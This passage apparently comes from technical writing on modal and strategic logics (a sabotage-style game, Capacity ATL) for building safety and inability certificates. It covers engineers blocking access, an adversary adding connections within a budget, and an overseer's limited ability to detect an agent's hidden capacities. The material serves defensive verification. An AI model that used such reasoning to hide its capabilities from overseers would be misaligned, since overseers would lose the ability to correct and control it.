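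Catta and colleagues' example is a server with a login page, an error page, an ordinary module and an administrator module. With a budget of 2 per step, a security engineer can keep a user out of the administrator module permanently by removing the connections to it, unless the user is already inside. If the user is on the error page and an accomplice can add connections, the engineer can still guarantee that the user stays out when the accomplice's budget is 1, but not when it is 2.

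This offers a way to test a certificate against structural errors. The angel may add a connection between any two states, including one that the engineer never listed, so a formula can express that the system stays safe despite any additions within a given budget. The safety argument then depends on the costs assigned to those additions. If a direct connection to U costs no more than the angel's budget, the angel can add it immediately. If it costs more, somebody has to justify that cost. The logics also have only one traveller, so they cannot represent the simultaneous choices of the builder and the deployer.

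An agent may also have access that others do not know about. In Ballot, Malvone and colleagues' *Capacity ATL* (2023), each agent has a hidden "capacity" that determines which actions it can take for the whole run. Formulas can express whether the other agents can work out that capacity. For example, an overseer that can infer from the system's states that the builder has used channel 3 knows that the builder has access, but it cannot tell a builder that has never used the channel from one without access. For an inability certificate, the engineer can avoid having to identify the capacities by giving C every action that any capacity would allow. *Capacity ATL* defines the logic but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves capacities that change during a run to future work.
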